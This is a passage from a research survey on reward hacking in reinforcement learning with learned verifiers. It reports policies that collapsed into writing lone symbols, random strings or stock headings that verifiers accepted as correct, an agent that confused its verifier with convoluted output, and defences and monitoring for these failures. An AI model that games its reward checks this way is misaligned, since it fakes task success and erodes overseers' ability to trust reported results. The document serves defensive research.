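Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, with R1-Distill-Verifier rechecking the answers that Math-Verify rejected. At each checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o, a stronger judge, grade them to produce an oracle reward. If the training reward rises above the oracle reward, the policy is probably earning rewards for wrong answers.

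The two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped but the oracle reward did not, and towards the end of the run the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had stopped answering many questions and was writing a single symbol or a long string of random characters instead. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks also collapsed.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the training objective depends only on the probability that the verifier accepts a response, so it doesn't distinguish correct responses from accepted errors. Suppose a policy fails a hard question seven times and writes a lone symbol on the eighth attempt. If the verifier accepts the symbol, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each of the seven real attempts −0.38. The verifier may accept the same symbol on many questions, whereas a wrong number may be accepted on only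 one.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines this difference directly. Its experiments use a verifier that accepts chosen wrong strings, and they vary how many questions share the same string while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. Sharing a string across questions can amplify reward hacking, as the example suggests, but it can also suppress it.

For the reward to jump, the policy must also have found the strings the verifier accepted most often, or used them mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. In the probing study, R1-Distill-Verifier accepted 29.5% of lone symbols. In a similar run with xVerify, real answers earned a reward about 55% of the time late in training, so answering every question with a random symbol would have lowered the reward.

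The same verifier failed on two other training sets. The first two rows below show average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Each trained policy's score comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

| Training data | Rewards diverge | Before training | Math-Verify alone | With R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Iteration 450 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
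| Skywork-OR1 | Step 400 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | Step 200 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the best checkpoint was slightly better than training with rules alone, so the table does not show the later collapse. On WebInstruct-Verified, the training reward ended about 0.2 above the oracle reward, and even the best checkpoint was no better than the untrained policy. The two rewards diverged earliest on the dataset where Math-Verify rejects the most correct answers. Real answers earn less reward there without the learned verifier, which may make non-answers relatively more rewarding, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

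The general-verifier accepted many non-answers in the probing study, but policies did not exploit it in Huang and colleagues' runs. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later reported in *AdvJudge-Zero* that all five of their training runs that used the general-verifier as the reward collapsed.

Training with the original 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the verifier also showed no sign of reward hacking, although the model accepted 23.6% of lone symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit it. But a policy of the same size and origin did exploit R1-Distill-Verifier, which accepted lone symbols only slightly more often. Another possible reason is that the original model's prompt included a warning about nonsense.

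Large judges can fail in the same way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues began their study after one of their training runs collapsed. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the finished policy on 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only the same short heading, yet the judge rated about 90% of its responses correct.

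That run included a small penalty for moving away from the original policy (a coefficient of 0.01), while Huang and colleagues set theirs to zero. A coefficient of 0.01 therefore doesn't guarantee protection against collapse, though a larger one might have slowed it.

In earlier experiments with random verifier errors, false positives and false negatives did roughly similar harm. This can change when a policy learns which errors to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied tasks outside mathematics in which a program could calculate the true reward. As verifier error increased, damage grew 2.3 times more steeply with verifiers that were too lenient than with those that were too strict.

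### The run with xVerify

Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepScaleR experiment with xVerify-3B in place of R1-Distill-Verifier. This time the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward at every recorded checkpoint, and the gap didn't grow.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 15.2% |
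| 400 | 0.555 | 0.552 | 16.2% |
| 450 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.556 | 0.553 | 21.7% |

The final AIME score was also slightly higher than 20.4%, the best result from the other verifiers on this dataset. The recorded run ends about 100 steps after the R1-Distill-Verifier run began to go wrong. A learned verifier can therefore remain reliable over a full training run, but a longer run or a stronger policy might still expose a weakness.

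### Why verifiers accept non-answers

Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why xVerify did better than the verifiers that reason. First, a reasoning verifier writes free text before its verdict, so text in the answer can affect the verdict by influencing that reasoning, whereas a label-only verifier writes no intermediate text. Second, they suggest that training only on the final label teaches a verifier to ignore superficial features, while a model trained to write whole judgments may pick up misleading associations with style.

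The two failures published in full don't involve persuasive text, however. In one, the question asks for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference is 0.3, and the answer is a single brace. R1-Distill-Verifier read the brace as the set {0.3} and then argued that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. In effect, it copied the missing answer from the reference. In the other, it repeated a string of random characters and declared it equal to 2039191 without giving an argument. Reasoning gave the verifier room to go wrong in both cases.

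A fairer test of reasoning compares the same model with and without it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues did this with four general-purpose models. With reasoning, each model judged every answer five times, and the majority verdict was used. The table shows the average percentage of non-answers accepted, first with an immediate verdict and then with reasoning and voting.

| Judge | General subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
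|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 35 | 15 → 24 | 13 → 88 | 22 → 52 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51 → 5 | 62 → 35 | 88 → 96 | 79 → 81 | 54 → 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 31 | 83 → 48 | 79 → 78 | 86 → 43 | 82 → 8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 66 → 43 | 77 → 67 | 83 → 97 | 88 → 83 | 89 → 57 |

Reasoning before the verdict made Qwen2.5-7B accept non-answers much more often, as Huang and colleagues would expect. But it lowered the acceptance rate for Llama-3-8B on every test set, and in 12 of the 20 comparisons overall. Immediate verdicts were also unreliable, with Llama-3-70B accepting more than 80% of the non-answers on all three mathematics sets when it replied with a single word.

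Zhao, Liu and colleagues propose a different explanation for the largest models. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and then compared its own solution, rather than the response, with the reference. A judge that does this will accept any response to a question it can solve. This would explain why removing the question helped Qwen2.5-72B so much in mathematics, since the model then had nothing to solve.

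Solving the problem instead of comparing the response with the reference answer is probably one of several causes. It would explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted fewer non-answers as problems became harder, from 88% on the easy GSM8K problems to 79% on MATH and 54% on the much harder AIME. But Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more on harder problems, reaching 89% on AIME, and the 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier accepted 87% there. Neither model could have solved nearly that many AIME problems. Removing the question also lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions.

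Label-only output may not be the reason for xVerify's success, because xVerify and R1-Distill-Verifier also differ in size, base model and training data. The data could explain R1-Distill-Verifier's weakness, since it learned from one model's answers to 1,000 questions, while xVerify learned from many models' answers. Small size can't explain it, because the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify resisted non-answers even better than the larger xVerify.

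TinyV and TinyV-Think would make a better comparison, because Xu and colleagues trained both on the same labels and added reasoning to only one. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested either model, so TinyV's resistance to non-answers is unknown. Neither group tested CompassVerifier.

### Training verifiers to reject non-answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a verifier called Master-RM by adding non-answers to its training data. They started with 160,000 labelled responses that another team used to train Tencent's Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence, which usually just restates the task. They labelled these sentences as incorrect and added them to the original data. None of the added sentences matched the ten non-answers in the test.

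The table's first two columns show the average and highest percentage of non-answers accepted across the five test sets. The last two show accuracy on the ordinary and hard parts of the May 2025 VerifyBench.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| Tencent's Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
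| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.2 | 86.8 |
| general-verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 | 78.3 |

The first three judges share a base model, so comparing them shows what each stage of training added. Ordinary labelled responses reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra non-answers reduced it to 0.1%. The extra non-answers helped most on NaturalReasoning, where Tencent's verifier still accepted 5.2%. Accuracy on real answers hardly changed, so Master-RM didn't become robust by rejecting everything.

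Qwen2.5-72B supplied the labels for Tencent's verifier and accepts two thirds of the non-answers, but surprisingly the verifier doesn't share this fault. It probably avoided the fault because its training data contained few non-answers for Qwen2.5-72B to mislabel. Fine-tuning made R1-Distill-Verifier easier to fool, but it doesn't always have this effect.

Master-RM was tested on a fixed list of strings, while a policy in training can keep searching for new ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also accepted phrases similar in meaning to their original non-answers, one of them on half of GSM8K. Blocking only known strings will therefore leave many others that still work. Master-RM's success on strings it had never seen is encouraging, but a training run would be a harder test.

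### Other defences

Liu and colleagues gave CompassVerifier a separate "invalid" label for broken responses. On VerifierBench with all three labels, CompassVerifier-7B was 85.8% accurate, compared with 74.4% for both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

The "invalid" label doesn't change the reward, because Liu and colleagues gave 0 to both incorrect and invalid responses. It helps only if learning to recognise invalid responses makes the verifier less likely to mark them correct, or if developers watch for a sudden rise in invalid verdicts. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with CompassVerifier did well on tests graded by Math-Verify, so they hadn't started producing nonsense. But no comparison with a two-label version shows whether the third label was responsible.

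Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules have high precision and recall, and a hybrid elsewhere, with a label-only verifier as the second step. The xVerify run supports this advice, but the results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B show that asking a general-purpose model for an immediate verdict isn't enough. Developers should therefore test the verifier and prompt they plan to use on non-answers before training.

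Leaving the question out of the verifier's input is easy and often effective, but a verifier without the question will miss some errors that take judgment to catch, such as an unsimplified expression. Zhao, Liu and colleagues recommend leaving it out for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects, where a verifier often needs the question to compare two answers.

A separate check on the form of a response can also help. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward learned to write convoluted output that confused the language model inside the verifier. After the developers added a general check on style, the exploit stopped in later experiments. For short mathematical answers, a similar check could reject blanks and random characters before they reach the learned verifier.

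Developers can use monitoring to decide when to stop a run and return to an earlier checkpoint, though it doesn't prevent reward hacking. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward was below 0.004 in a healthy run and about 0.2 in the WebInstruct-Verified run. Monitoring needs only a sample of answers at each checkpoint, so a judge that is too expensive for training can still serve as the oracle.

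The oracle must have different weaknesses from the verifier. GPT-4o accepted one of the stock phrases on 53.6% of GSM8K questions, so a policy that settled on that phrase could raise both the verifier's reward and the oracle's. An imperfect oracle can still be useful. GPT-4o accepted the heading from Zhao, Liu and colleagues' collapsed run on 21% to 29% of general questions, while their judge rated about 90% of that policy's responses correct, so the gap between the two rates would have been obvious.

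Developers can also read a few dozen responses or track their average length, which fell sharply in that run. Tracking length would miss a policy that writes long strings of random characters, but a person reading the responses would notice them immediately. Errors of judgment are harder to catch in these ways, because an answer with one missing part or a wrong endpoint looks normal until someone checks it against the question.
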